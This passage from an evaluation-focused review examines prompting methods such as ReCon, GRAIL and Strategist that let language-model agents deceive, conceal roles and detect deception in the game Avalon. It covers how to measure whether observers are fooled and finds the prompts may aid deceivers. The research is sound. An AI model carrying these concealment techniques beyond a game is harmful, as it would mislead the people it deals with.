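Tree-of-Thoughts also uses computation differently from ReCon. It generates alternatives and chooses among them, whereas ReCon criticizes a draft and rewrites it. A model could gain much more from rewriting than from choosing, even if the criticism had nothing to do with other players' perspectives.

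ReCon without the second-order step is closer to the right control, because the agent still reconsiders its draft but doesn't separately analyze the listeners. With Claude, this version won 60.0% of games in the larger sample, against 73.7% for full ReCon. With ChatGPT, it won about 45%, against 83.3%. These results favor perspective-taking over reconsidering the draft alone, though the Claude difference could be chance. Full ReCon also uses one more prompt, which could explain part of the difference.

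To separate the two explanations, a researcher could replace the second-order prompt with a neutral one of similar length, such as "List the strengths and weaknesses of your draft," and keep the model, the number of calls and the final revision the same. If full ReCon still won more often, the additional wins would have to come from the content of the second-order prompt.

### What a team's win rate can show

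To win, the loyal side must complete three quests and then survive the Assassin's guess at who Merlin is. Its win rate is therefore the share of games in which it completes three quests, multiplied by the share of those games in which the Assassin guesses wrong. Completing quests depends largely on identifying the evil players, and surviving the guess depends largely on hiding Merlin's identity.

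A low win rate alone doesn't show whether the good team had trouble completing quests or hiding Merlin. The chain-of-thought agents' 15% could mean that they completed three quests in only 20% of games, after which the Assassin guessed wrong three times out of four. In that case, they need to get better at identifying evil players. It could also mean that they completed three quests in 60% of games, but the Assassin then found Merlin three times out of four, in which case they need to get better at hiding Merlin's identity.

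We can infer more from a high win rate, because both shares must be at least as high as their product. If the ChatGPT team won 15 of 18 games with ReCon, it completed three quests in at least 15, and the Assassin correctly named Merlin at most three times. A random one-in-four guess would have been right four or five times in 18 games, so these results give no sign that the Assassin learned anything useful from Merlin's behavior.

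The Assassin's poor record doesn't prove that Merlin hid well. The Assassin, which used chain-of-thought prompting, may have missed clues that a person would have noticed.

Against an Assassin that guesses at random, even a loyal team that always completes three quests should win only 75% of the time. ReCon's win rates of 73.7% to 83.3% are around that limit, given the small samples. If the Assassin was guessing more or less at random, hiding Merlin any better could not have raised the win rate in these games.

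Completing quests is also an imperfect measure of how well the loyal players identified the evil ones. Merlin knows both evil players from the start, and the other loyal players can succeed by following his suggestions without working anything out. The evil agents' instruction to sabotage by default also made the task easier. A team could also correctly identify both evil players and still lose because Merlin gave himself away.

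The evil side's 70.6% win rate with ReCon could likewise come from better concealment during quests, more persuasive arguments for bad teams, or better guesses about who Merlin is.

Counting how many games reached the Assassin's guess, and how many of those guesses were correct, would separate most of these possibilities. If removing the second-order step mainly made the Assassin more accurate, that would support the idea that the step helps Merlin hide. If it mainly reduced the number of completed quests, the step would be helping in some other way, perhaps by making speeches more persuasive.

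The win rates also don't show which players benefited, because the whole side used the same method. Most of the gain might come from Merlin hiding better or from the Loyal Servants choosing better teams. Giving ReCon to one role at a time, while the other loyal players kept chain-of-thought prompting, would show which roles benefit enough to justify the additional model calls.

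## Measuring concealment and identification directly

Win rates combine two skills, so Wang and colleagues also compared individual speeches. They ran 20 games with ChatGPT. Whenever the game prompted a loyal player, they generated four responses to the same prompt: with full ReCon, with ReCon minus refinement contemplation, with ReCon minus formulation contemplation, and with chain-of-thought prompting. This produced more than 2,300 responses. GPT-4 then served as a judge model, choosing the better of two responses on each of six criteria:

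- **Concealment:** how well the player avoids exposing information that others should not have.
- **Logic:** whether the analysis of the game makes sense.
- **Contribution:** how much the statement helps the team succeed.
- **Persuasiveness:** how likely it is to influence other players' decisions.
- **Information:** how much useful information it provides.
- **Creativity:** how novel its views and strategies are.

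A method's score on a criterion is the share of pairs in which GPT-4 preferred it.

### What GPT-4 preferred

Every response came from a loyal player, so the concealment score does not directly measure whether ReCon helps Morgana or the Assassin pass as loyal. The evil side's win rate is the only figure in the paper relevant to that question.

The score is also a weak measure of how well Merlin hides, because it combines results from all four loyal players, two of whom are Loyal Servants with little to conceal. If each loyal player received about the same number of prompts, only about a quarter of the comparisons involved Merlin. In that case, if ReCon won 80% of Merlin's comparisons and 50% of the other players', its overall score would be only about 57.5%.

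Preferences are also relative, so a speech that names one evil player is preferred to one that names both, although either could get Merlin killed. The alternative responses were never used in a game, so no other player reacted to them.

GPT-4, used as the judge, preferred ReCon to chain-of-thought prompting on all six criteria, but versions with formulation contemplation scored lower on persuasiveness than Wang and colleagues expected. They attribute this to agents speaking more concisely when they think first, and making fewer rousing appeals such as "Let's unite!" If a judge rewards such appeals, its scores may reflect enthusiasm rather than persuasiveness. Checking how the listeners vote is an easier way to establish whether a speech persuaded anyone.

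Removing either perspective-taking step from full ReCon lowered its scores on every criterion, including concealment. In agents with only one stage, however, adding a perspective-taking step reduced concealment. This happened when an agent with only the first stage also guessed the other players' roles, and when an agent with only the second stage also considered how the other players would hear its speech. Both steps improved nearly all of these agents' other scores.

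The first result is easy to explain. An agent that has just written down who is evil has more to give away, and without the second stage nothing checks its speech. The second is more surprising, because the second-order step is supposed to prevent leaks. Perhaps analyzing what might expose the agent puts the secret into the text just before the agent speaks. Wang and colleagues conclude that each perspective-taking step needs the other stage to keep information private. A builder who adds only a listener check to a simple agent should therefore test whether it leaks more than before.

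### GPT-4 as both writer and judge

Because GPT-4 revised ReCon's speeches but not the baseline's, the judge was often choosing between GPT-4's writing and a weaker model's. It may have favored phrasing like its own, or better prose, even though the criteria had nothing to do with style.

Some comparisons avoid this problem. GPT-4 writes the final speech both in full ReCon and in the versions that each omit one of the two perspective-taking steps, so a bias toward its own style should not favor either. Full ReCon did better on all six criteria. This is better evidence for the two steps than ReCon's win over chain-of-thought prompting.

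Even with matched writers, GPT-4 both revises the speech to remove what it identifies as a leak and judges which speech leaks less. If it misses some kind of clue when revising, such as Merlin always being right about team proposals, it will also miss that clue when judging, though an Assassin running on another model might detect it.

Saad and colleagues avoided having a model judge its own writing when they compared ReCon with ReAct. GPT-5.4 wrote the reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged it without knowing which method had produced which text. But the judge always saw the ReAct version first, so a preference for the first or second text could have affected its choices. Showing every pair in both orders would fix this but would require twice as many calls.

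### What the human check established

Wang and colleagues had people check GPT-4's verdicts. Twelve annotators who knew Avalon each assessed 18 of 216 randomly selected dialogues:

| Annotators' response to GPT-4 | Dialogues | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full agreement | 56 | 25.93% |
| Majority agreement | 102 | 47.22% |
| Majority disagreement | 48 | 22.22% |
| Full disagreement | 10 | 4.63% |

The first two rows add up to the reported agreement rate of 73.15%.

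The meaning of "majority" here is unclear. The paper describes the categories as levels of human consensus, but 12 people assessed 18 dialogues each, which gives only one assessment for each of the 216 dialogues. "Majority" may instead mean that each annotator looked at all six verdicts on a dialogue and agreed with most of them. If so, and if "majority agreement" means agreeing with four or five of the six verdicts and "majority disagreement" means agreeing with one or two, people agreed with between 61% and 73% of the individual verdicts.

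The categories also suggest that annotators saw GPT-4's verdict before giving their own, which may have raised agreement because people tend to accept a plausible answer they are shown. Mixing in some reversed verdicts would have measured this effect. If annotators had accepted 60% of those too, a 73% agreement rate would be little evidence that GPT-4's verdicts were correct.

To test the result, Wang and colleagues used a chi-square test, which compares observed counts with the counts a hypothesis predicts. Their hypothesis was an even split, with 108 agreements and 108 disagreements. The actual counts were 158 and 58, which gives:

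(158 − 108)² / 108 + (58 − 108)² / 108 = 46.3

If annotators were evenly split between agreeing and disagreeing with GPT-4, a value this large would occur about once in 100 billion samples. The test therefore shows that these annotators agreed with GPT-4 more often than they disagreed, but not that GPT-4 was right or that 73% agreement is good enough. An even split is also the wrong comparison if seeing GPT-4's verdict made the annotators more likely to agree.

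The overall rate also does not show how reliable the concealment verdicts were. People could have agreed with GPT-4 78% of the time on the other five criteria and 50% of the time on concealment, and the overall rate would still be about 73%.

The human check by Saad and colleagues is a better example to follow. Besides not knowing the players' roles, their two annotators did not know which method had produced each text or what the judge had chosen, and each method appeared first in half of the 100 pairs. The annotators made the same choice on 97 pairs, which gives a kappa of 0.94. Kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If chance agreement is one half, the 73.15% agreement in the ReCon check would give a kappa of only about 0.46.

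Unlike the annotators, the judge had the true roles when it broke ties. It nearly always chose the same text as they did, so having the roles seems to have made little difference. The judgments covered whole pieces of reasoning, however, and people may find it harder to agree on how much a single speech reveals.

### Scoring identification

Avalon has a correct answer to who is evil, so researchers can measure identification without a judge model. *Beyond Survival* (2025), a benchmark for social deduction games, scores a model's votes and role guesses separately from its speech. About half the models it tested scored below 0.50.

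**Votes on teams.** A loyal player should reject any team that includes an evil player. Precision is the share of rejected teams that did include one, and recall is the share of teams with an evil player that the agent rejected. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the agent votes on ten teams, six of which include an evil player, and rejects five teams, four of them correctly. Its precision is 4/5, its recall is 4/6 and its F1 is 0.73. An agent that rejected all ten would have a precision of 6/10, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.75, so it would score higher without identifying anyone.

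Larger teams make this worse. If leaders chose at random, 60% of two-player teams, 80% of three-player teams and 93% of four-player teams would include an evil player. Rejecting every team would then give F1 scores of 0.75, 0.89 and 0.97, respectively.

Balanced accuracy solves this problem by averaging the share of bad teams rejected and the share of all-loyal teams approved. The agent in the example scores (4/6 + 3/4) / 2, or 0.71, while the agent that rejects everything scores 0.50. Loyal Servants are the best players to score this way, because Merlin starts out knowing who is evil and may approve a bad team as cover. If the rules make a fifth rejection lose the game, votes on the final proposal need to be treated separately.

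**Naming the evil players.** The agent can also simply name its suspects. Saad and colleagues score these answers by exact match, meaning both evil players and nobody else, and by F1. If Players 1 and 2 are evil, a Loyal Servant's possible answers score as follows:

| Players named | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | No |
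| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | No |
| All five others | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 | No |
| 1 and 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | No |

F1 gives more credit for accusing everyone than for naming two players and getting one right. Two random names would earn 0.40 on average.

This affects how to read the results for the detectors that Saad and colleagues trained. They started with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and fine-tuned it on reference answers from their generated games. They then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for higher-scoring answers. They tested it on 25 generated games that it had not seen and on 20 games played by people. The last row of the table is a calculation for an agent that always accuses everyone:

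| Detector | Generated games: exact match | Generated games: F1 | Human games: exact match | Human games: F1 over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 24.0% | 0.58 | 40.0% | 0.46 |
| Fine-tuned | 36.0% | 0.70 | 46.7% | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuned, then original rewards | 33.3% | 0.78 | 30.0% | 0.57 |
| Fine-tuned, then revised rewards | 64.0% | 0.86 | 40.0% | 0.60 |
| Accuses everyone | 0% | 0.67 | 0% | 0.57 |

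Reinforcement learning with the original rewards raised F1 on the generated games, while the exact-match rate fell slightly. Saad and colleagues point out that their F1 reward gives partial credit to answers with extra names, and that this version of the model named more players per round in the human games.

They also report that every trained detector beat the untrained model on F1 in the human games, mainly through higher recall. But none of the averages in the table is far from 0.57, the F1 an agent would get by accusing everyone. The detectors clearly did more than accuse everyone, since they sometimes named exactly the right pair, but F1 alone cannot show how much they improved. The exact-match results on human games are mixed.

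The revised rewards worked much better on the generated games. A version that also learned to label the players' tactics found the exact pair in 18 of the 25 games. Claude Opus 5.5 also found it in 18, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 14. Random guessing would find it in about four.

Asking an agent for its beliefs after every quest shows when it worked out the players' roles. In one *InMind* task, the model assigns a role to every player after each round, and the scoring gives later rounds more weight because more evidence is available. This is one of four tasks based on 30 recorded games among experienced players, one of whom wrote notes on their reasoning as the games progressed. In another task, the model fills in player names removed from those notes. Most of the 11 models tested adapted poorly as the games developed.

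A weighted total can hide whether an agent identified the evil pair after the second quest or after the fourth, when it is almost too late to use the answer. That difference matters to a builder, so it is better to report each round separately, alongside the score of a simple strategy. For example, a Loyal Servant who calls all five other players loyal is right about three of them, or 60%, and one who assigns the five remaining roles at random gets 20% right on average.

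The available evidence also limits what the agent can know. In the earlier example where two failed quests had no members in common, four evil pairs remained possible, so a perfect reasoner that ignored the conversation could give the true pair only a 25% chance. An agent that gives it 40% has probably learned something from the conversation, while one that gives it 10% has misread the record or been misled.

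To average this over many games, a builder can score each game as the logarithm of the agent's probability divided by the probability from the quest record. In base 2, the first agent scores log₂(0.40/0.25), or +0.68, and the second scores log₂(0.10/0.25), or −1.32. An agent that copies the count scores zero. The builder needs to set a minimum probability, such as 1%, because a single zero for the true pair would otherwise make the average negative infinity.

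Stated beliefs are useful only if the agent can express them properly and acts on them. A builder can check whether the agent acts on them by counting how often it approves a team with a player it has just called probably evil.

### Scoring how well evil players hide

An evil team can win without fooling anyone, so wins can be a poor measure of concealment. Mirakhor (2026) found this problem in a benchmark based on Among Us, a game in which impostors hide among the crew. The benchmark covers 21 model families and more than 8,700 games, and agents state their beliefs at fixed points during meetings. Ratings based on wins tracked how well crew members detected impostors, but did not reflect the impostors' skill at deception at all. The agents' stated beliefs were well calibrated, meaning their probabilities roughly matched how often they were right.

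The equivalent measure in Avalon is the probability observers assign to the evil players being evil. After each round, every observer privately estimates each player's chance of being evil, and the builder averages the estimates for Morgana and for the Assassin. A lower average means better concealment.

The initial probability that a player is evil depends on the observer. A Loyal Servant starts at 40% for each evil player. Percival starts at 50% for Morgana, because she is one of the two players in his hint, and 33% for the Assassin. Merlin is not a useful observer because he already knows who is evil.

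A low average can also reflect a lack of sabotage, so the builder should separate the effect of an evil player's words from the effect of the quest results. In the earlier example, Player 1 was on two failed quests, and a Loyal Servant should have given Player 1 an 80% chance of being evil. The builder first shows an observer in the Servant's position only the teams, votes and results. Suppose the observer answers 75%, then drops to 60% after the builder adds the conversation. The conversation lowered suspicion by 15 points, and the other 5 points of the gap from 80% come from the observer's own error.

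This comparison is especially useful for ReCon, because its sabotage instructions can expose an evil agent that speaks very well.

The same observers should judge every version of the agent, because a weak observer makes everyone look well hidden. They should read the log from outside the game, because asking a player to write down probabilities gives that player an extra reasoning step and may change its next move. Some observers should be people if the agent will play with people.

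The builder can also use an observer to test the second-order step on a single speech. The builder saves the agent's draft and its revision, adds each to a separate copy of the log, and asks the observer how much it suspects the agent in each copy. If suspicion of Morgana rises from 40% to 65% after the draft but only to 42% after the revision, the rewriting prevented 23 percentage points of suspicion.

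### Scoring how well Merlin hides

The natural measure of how well Merlin stays hidden is the Assassin's hit rate, which is the number of correct guesses divided by the number of games in which the Assassin gets to guess. Random guessing would give a hit rate of 25%. If the Assassin finds Merlin in 6 of 16 such games, the hit rate is 37.5%.

Of the 30 human games in *InMind*, 22 reached the Assassin's guess, and the Assassin correctly named Merlin in 41% of those, which must be 9 games. This is well above the 25% expected from random guessing, although the paper presents it as a sign of how difficult the task is. With so few games, the true rate could plausibly be between 23% and 61%, and random guessing would produce nine or more correct guesses about 7% of the time. So 41% is only a rough benchmark for Merlin agents. In Ellawela's five-player games, the Assassin found Merlin in at least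 67% of attempts, so those agents seem to have hidden less well than the human players, even allowing for there being one fewer candidate.

The Assassin's hit rate covers only games in which the loyal side completed three quests, so it can make an unhelpful Merlin look good. Suppose one Merlin agent's team completes three quests in 16 of 20 games and the Assassin guesses correctly in 6 of them, so the team wins 10. Another Merlin agent says almost nothing, and its team completes three quests in only 8 of 20 games. The Assassin guesses correctly in 2 of them, so the team wins 6. The Assassin's hit rate is lower against the quiet Merlin (25% versus 37.5%), even though that Merlin's team wins fewer games.

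Asking the Assassin to name a player at the end of every game, including those evil has already won, removes the selection effect. Asking for the probability that each player is Merlin gives more information. An Assassin that gives Merlin 30% and another player 35% will name the wrong player, even though it came close to identifying Merlin.

A measure of concealment should be paired with a measure of how much Merlin helps. The builder can place observers in the Loyal Servants' seats and ask what probability they assign to the true evil pair before and after Merlin speaks. If a speech raises that probability from 10% to 20% while the Assassin's probability for Merlin rises from 25% to 29%, Merlin has helped a good deal and revealed little about his role. A speech that changes neither probability doesn't expose Merlin further, but it doesn't help the Loyal Servants either. GPT-4's separate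 scores for concealment and information were an attempt to capture this trade-off, but they describe how a speech looks to a judge rather than what the listeners learn from it.

### Counting what agents do

Some measures can be calculated without information about players' beliefs. *LLM-Based Agent Society Investigation* (Lan, Hu and colleagues, 2023), an early study of ChatGPT agents playing Avalon, uses two that apply directly to evil players. The quest engagement rate is the share of rounds played in which a player joins the quest team. The failure vote rate is the share of quest cards that are sabotage cards.

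An evil player who goes on three of five quests and sabotages two of those three has an engagement rate of 60% and a failure vote rate of 67%. In a six-player game that lasts five quests, the teams have 16 places in total, so the average engagement rate is 53%. A rate well above that suggests that others trust the player, particularly if they keep approving teams that include the player after a failure. Both evil players in the complete game log that Wang and colleagues print had an engagement rate of zero.

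The failure vote rate is harder to interpret. A high rate brings the evil side closer to three failed quests but also gives the loyal side more evidence. The Assassin who led Percival to blame a Loyal Servant by not sabotaging the first quest had a rate of only 50%. For agents told to sabotage by default, the rate mostly measures how often they follow the prompt.

Lan and colleagues also looked for camouflage by recording whether agents disclosed, lied about or withheld their identity in the first round. This measures attempted deception, so a Morgana who claims to be loyal counts as camouflaged even if nobody believes her. Their persuasion measures come closer to capturing success, because they record how often agents propose themselves for a quest and how often they then get a place.

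### A test plan for the two skills

The following plan tests the two perspective-taking steps separately. It uses one model for every version of the agent and another for the observers.

1. **Save a set of positions.** Collect logs from at least 100 games, with the true roles, and stop each at several points. Every version then responds to the same positions, so differences in luck and in earlier play cancel out.
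2. **Test identification from the Loyal Servants' seats.** Ask each version for the probability of every possible evil pair, and compare its answer for the true pair with the count from the quest record. Run full ReCon and a version without the first-order step. Record votes too, scored by balanced accuracy.
3. **Test concealment from the seats of Merlin, Morgana and the Assassin.** These players already know who is evil, so poor identification cannot spoil the result. Have each version give a speech, add it to a copy of the log, and ask the observers for their probabilities. For Merlin, the observer takes the Assassin's seat. For the evil players, observers take the seats of Percival and the Loyal Servants.
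4. **Replace the second-order step instead of just removing it.** The neutral prompt suggested earlier, about the draft's strengths and weaknesses, can take its place.
5. **Measure what Merlin's speeches give the loyal side.** Use the change in the Servants' probability for the true evil pair, so that a version cannot win by saying nothing.
6. **Confirm the result in complete games.** Report how many games reach the Assassin's guess and how many guesses are correct. Detecting a fall in the hit rate from 41% to 25% would take about 135 guesses for each version, which is why most of the testing should use saved positions.

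If the steps work as intended, removing the first-order step should mainly make the Servants' beliefs less accurate. Replacing the second-order step should mainly make Merlin and the evil players easier to spot, with little effect on the Servants' private beliefs. If both changes harm identification and concealment equally, the prompts are probably helping more generally, such as by giving the model more room to reason.

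Positions from the same game are not independent, so the analysis should treat each game as one unit. Otherwise, a hundred speeches from five games may look like strong evidence when they reflect one Merlin's careless play. A simple method is to resample whole games with replacement, recalculate the difference between versions each time, and see how much it varies.

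## Testing the prompts with newer models and against other agents

Wang and colleagues tested ReCon on models from 2023. Other teams have since rebuilt it on newer models, usually as an opponent for their own agents. Their results show how well ReCon plays, but seldom how much its prompts contribute.

### The GRAIL tournament

Rahimirad and colleagues ran a tournament in 2025 to test GRAIL, their agent that tracks beliefs in a probability model. Each pairing played 20 games, with four copies of a loyal agent against two copies of an evil agent. ReCon and GRAIL both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before it answers. The other two agents ran on DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, which do.

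The game had no special roles such as Merlin, so the loyal side won as soon as it completed three quests. The table gives the loyal side's win rate. The last column and the last row are averages calculated from the other figures.

| Loyal team | Random evil side | ReCon evil side | DeepSeek-R1 evil side | o4-mini evil side | Average without random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 95% | 45% | 70% | 90% | 68% |
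| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 35% | 70% | 90% | 65% |
| ReCon | 80% | 15% | 50% | 25% | 30% |
| o4-mini | 70% | 5% | 25% | 50% | 27% |
| Average | 84% | 25% | 54% | 64% | |

A loyal team that acted at random lost every game.

As a loyal team, ReCon did about as well as o4-mini and much worse than the other two agents. The comparison with GRAIL is cleaner because both agents used GPT-4.1. GRAIL won 41 of its 60 games against language-model opponents and ReCon won 18, a gap far too large to be due to chance. GRAIL's belief tracker, which was trained on human games, was much more useful than ReCon's prompts for finding evil players in this version of the game.

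ReCon was the strongest evil team in the tournament. It won 60 of 80 games, compared with 37 for DeepSeek-R1 and 29 for o4-mini, and all four loyal teams in the table had their worst results against it.

### Whether the prompts help detection more than deception

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people could use ReCon to deceive, but argue that it helps more with detecting deception. Their evidence comes from two sets of ChatGPT games, in which the loyal side won 15.0% when both sides used chain-of-thought prompting and 19.4% when both used ReCon. The higher win rate means that the loyal side gained more from ReCon, on the assumption that a method that helped both sides equally would leave the balance unchanged.

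The win rate rises by only 4.4 percentage points as printed, or by 14.4 if, as seems likely, the 19.4% is a misprint for 29.4%. The corrected rates probably represent 3 wins in 20 games and 5 in 17. The interval around the difference runs from about −12 to 40 points, so the results are also consistent with the method helping the evil side more.

This small remainder is the difference between two large effects. Giving ReCon to the loyal side raised its win rate by 68 points, and then giving it to the evil side as well lowered the loyal side's win rate by about 54. The two sides' gains are hard to compare because the loyal side made its gain against a weaker opponent. The evil side also had less room to improve, since it was already winning 85% of games at the start and could gain only 15 points, while the loyal side could gain 85.

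The tournament results suggest the opposite, since ReCon ranked first of three evil teams and third of four loyal ones. But no team ran GPT-4.1 with a plain prompt, so the ranking may reflect only the model and not the prompts. ReCon won 30% of its games as the loyal side and 75% as the evil side. If plain GPT-4.1 would have won 10% and 80%, for example, the prompts would have helped the loyal side and slightly hurt the evil side.

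The missing roles also favor the evil side. In full Avalon, the second-order step should help Merlin hide what he knows. Here, no loyal player has a secret, so the step is of little use to the loyal team, while both evil players still need to conceal their role. A tournament with Merlin and the Assassin could therefore give a different ranking.

The two sides also received different prompts, and Rahimirad and colleagues say this makes the sides hard to compare directly. The paper includes the prompts for GRAIL and the reasoning agents but none for ReCon, so it is unclear how closely this version of ReCon follows the original, or whether its evil players had to sabotage by default.

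With only 20 games per pairing, individual results are imprecise. ReCon's 15% win rate against itself is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 5% to 36%. ReCon also did worse against o4-mini (25%) than against DeepSeek-R1 (50%), which is odd because every other loyal team did at least as well against o4-mini as against DeepSeek-R1. However, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

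Neither set of games supports the claim that ReCon helps detection more than deception. The tournament gives some reason to suspect the opposite when only the evil side has something to hide. Anyone releasing such an agent should assume that the prompts can help a deceiver at least as much as a player trying to detect deception.

### Votes by round and mixed teams

Rahimirad and colleagues also scored the loyal agents' votes with F1. GRAIL scored highest, and its votes stayed accurate in the later rounds. ReCon's and o4-mini's scores fell in round five, when the game's history is longest.

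That drop is worse than it looks, because an agent can score well on round five's four-player teams just by rejecting them all. A low score therefore means that ReCon agents were approving bad teams for the deciding quest. Some of those votes may have been deliberate, because five rejections in a row also lose the game. Only close games reach round five, but that is true for every agent.

The length of the discussion log is a plausible cause. GRAIL gives its language model only the current round's messages and a short list of earlier quest teams and results, while ReCon's original design puts the whole log into each prompt. Replacing old discussion with a list of teams, votes and results would be easy to test.

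The tournament also included loyal teams that mixed the two agents:

| Loyal team | Wins against ReCon | Wins against o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 4 ReCon | 15% | 25% |
| 3 ReCon, 1 GRAIL | 20% | 25% |
| 2 ReCon, 2 GRAIL | 20% | 65% |
| 1 ReCon, 3 GRAIL | 40% | 90% |
| 4 GRAIL | 45% | 90% |

One GRAIL agent made almost no difference, and replacing the last ReCon agent made little difference either. The voting rule may explain this. A team needs four approvals out of six, so three players can block any team they distrust. Three GRAIL agents can do that alone, while one or two need ReCon agents to vote with them. GRAIL agents also propose better teams when they lead, so blocking probably doesn't fully explain the results.

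One agent that reasons well is unlikely to make up for a weak team. A single GRAIL agent may identify the evil players, but it still has to convince the others, and Rahimirad and colleagues concede that it often fails to present its reasoning persuasively.

### GRAIL's games against people

Rahimirad and colleagues then tested GRAIL with 44 student volunteers. In each game, two people played the evil side, and one person joined three agents on the loyal side. Each group played one game with GRAIL agents and one with o4-mini agents, and the order varied. The participants did not know that some players were agents. Two groups played in the same room at once, so that six people were present. The agents' messages appeared after a delay that imitated typing.

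Teams with GRAIL won 10 of their 15 games (67%), and teams with o4-mini won 4 of 15 (27%). This difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054), but GRAIL's votes had a significantly higher F1 than those of both o4-mini and the human players.

Participants also rated each loyal player's comments for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. The evil players, who knew which suspicions were right, gave GRAIL 3.9, their human opponents 3.6 and o4-mini 3.0. But GRAIL tended to repeat itself, and some participants noticed that not every player was human.

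The study did not include ReCon, so it does not show how ReCon's speeches would affect human listeners. It does offer some evidence that people deceive better than language models. In long games against agents, GRAIL's estimates of who was evil were usually almost certain by the end. Against people, its estimates still separated loyal from evil players but were less certain. Analyzing the conversation also made more difference in games against people.

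GRAIL was trained on human games, so unfamiliarity with human play is unlikely to fully explain its uncertainty. The instructions may be a simpler explanation, since the reasoning agents had to sabotage quests by default, while people could let a quest succeed whenever they liked and so leave less evidence.

Win rates tell a different story. The table puts the human evil teams beside the agents from the tournament:

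| Evil side | Wins against GRAIL | Wins against o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| ReCon | 55% | 95% |
| People | 33% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30% | 75% |
| o4-mini | 10% | 50% |

The comparison is rough because the loyal teams facing people had one human member and the samples are small. Still, the human evil teams won about as often as DeepSeek-R1 and less often than ReCon. People were harder to read, but this didn't clearly help them win. One reason could be GRAIL's 50% threshold for rejecting a team, which lets it vote correctly without being sure.

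### Question sheets learned through self-play

ReCon uses questions written by hand, while *STRATEGIST* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2024) has a language model develop the questions by playing against copies of itself. Its agent, Strategist, answers a sheet of questions before it speaks, and the answers become part of the prompt for its speech.

The improvement process repeats four steps:

1. Take an existing strategy and find the moments in its simulated games where its forecast was furthest off.
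2. Describe those moments to the language model and ask for ideas, which go into a queue.
3. Have the model apply one idea to one strategy.
4. Play the new strategy against others, and raise or lower the idea's score according to the result.

The queue lets the process apply an idea that worked in one strategy to another. It also changes one thing at a time, so a builder can see which change helped.

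One of the resulting sheets has the player explain whom they suspect and why, then write a subtle statement that casts doubt on those players without accusing them directly. The suspicion question serves the same purpose as ReCon's first-order step. The sheet tells the player to conceal while drafting, whereas in ReCon the player drafts freely and checks the draft afterwards.

Strategist chooses its moves separately. The language model writes a short program that estimates each player's chance of winning from a given position, and a tree search looks several moves ahead for the best option.

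Strategist won 61.1% of its games against ReCon, and ReCon won 38.9%, with a margin of 5.5 points on each figure. If that margin is a standard error, the difference is probably not due to chance. But the result is weak evidence about ReCon's prompts. Light and colleagues describe their version of ReCon in one sentence, saying that it asks the agent "to recursively contemplate", and don't mention a role guess, a draft or a revision. Strategist also used tree search, so it may have won through better votes and team choices instead of better speeches.

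The simpler ReAct method won 47.5% of its games against Strategist, while this version of ReCon won 38.9%. The difference could be chance, but there is no sign here that "recursive contemplation" improved on ordinary reasoning. The original ReCon might have done better.

Better question sheets may help an evil player hide more easily than they help Merlin, who also has to be useful. Light and colleagues had opponents rate the agents' dialogue on a scale from −2 to 2. Their improvement process raised the Assassin's score by 1.98 points and Merlin's by 0.88. Four rival methods raised the Assassin's score by at least 1.81 and Merlin's by at most 0.62. This evidence is weak, though, because the ratings may not measure the same thing for both roles.

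### How well Strategist hid from people

Light and colleagues also collected 30 games in which one person played with five Strategist agents. The games included Merlin and the Assassin but not Percival. People won 36.7% of the time and Strategist 33.3%, which Light and colleagues describe as comparable.

Those rates are suspiciously low. If each side won half the games, the average player would win half the time. Four of the six players are loyal, so the lowest possible average is one third, which occurs only when the evil side wins every game. If the reported rates cover all seats about equally, the evil side must have won most of these games. A player's result would then depend largely on which role they drew, so similar win rates would be weak evidence about skill.

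In the survey, Strategist scored higher than people on concealment and lower on reasoning, deduction and cooperation. Because the participants rated the agents but an experimenter rated the participants, differences between the raters could account for some of the gap.

The voting records are better evidence. People voted differently depending on their role, which gave observers clues about who held which role. Strategist voted more uniformly across roles. When it played Merlin, it also mixed more wrong votes in with the right ones, so its record revealed less of Merlin's knowledge.

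ReCon's second-order step does not cover this form of concealment because it checks only the speech. A Merlin who speaks vaguely but votes correctly every time is still easy to spot. But when a random vote is wrong, it can put an evil player on a quest, which may partly explain the low scores for cooperation.

### What the additional prompts cost

ReCon needs four model calls for each speech, and each call repeats much of the same context. Light and colleagues counted about 246 tokens (words or parts of words) per round for their version of ReCon, and 248 for Strategist in the same games. ReAct used 56 in its own games against Strategist, so ReCon used more than four times as many tokens as ReAct for no visible gain.

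Rahimirad and colleagues found that GRAIL produced less than a tenth as many output tokens as any other agent they tested, including ReCon. GRAIL used about 126,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens per game. The reasoning agents used about as much input but produced about 45,000 output tokens. ReCon needed far more input than GRAIL because of its repeated prompts.

When people are playing, delay matters as much as money. DeepSeek-R1 took 85 seconds per turn on average, and the time varied greatly. GRAIL took 20 seconds with the largest Llama model. The human study used o4-mini instead of DeepSeek-R1 because DeepSeek-R1 was slow and sometimes did not respond. ReCon's calls cannot be run in parallel to save time, because each uses the previous answer.

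Paying for a larger model does not always help either. When Rahimirad and colleagues ran their reasoning agent's prompts on Llama 3.1, the 405-billion-parameter version won less often than the 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model was too agreeable, and its loyal agents gave in when evil players asked to join the team.

### Evil agents in 2026

Recent models can plan a deception without ReCon's steps. Ellawela's GPT-5.1 agents received only a short prompt, which told evil players to create confusion while appearing trustworthy. The model reasoned internally, with reasoning effort set to low, medium or high.

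Evil players let an early quest succeed to earn trust in 9 of 12 games at the medium and high reasoning settings, compared with 27 of 76 at the low setting. Chance would rarely produce such a gap, but 12 games is a small sample, and the agents in those games remembered earlier ones and could have learned the strategy from them. An agent that follows ReCon's instruction to sabotage by default can't use this strategy, so the instruction probably does more harm with a current model than it did in 2023.

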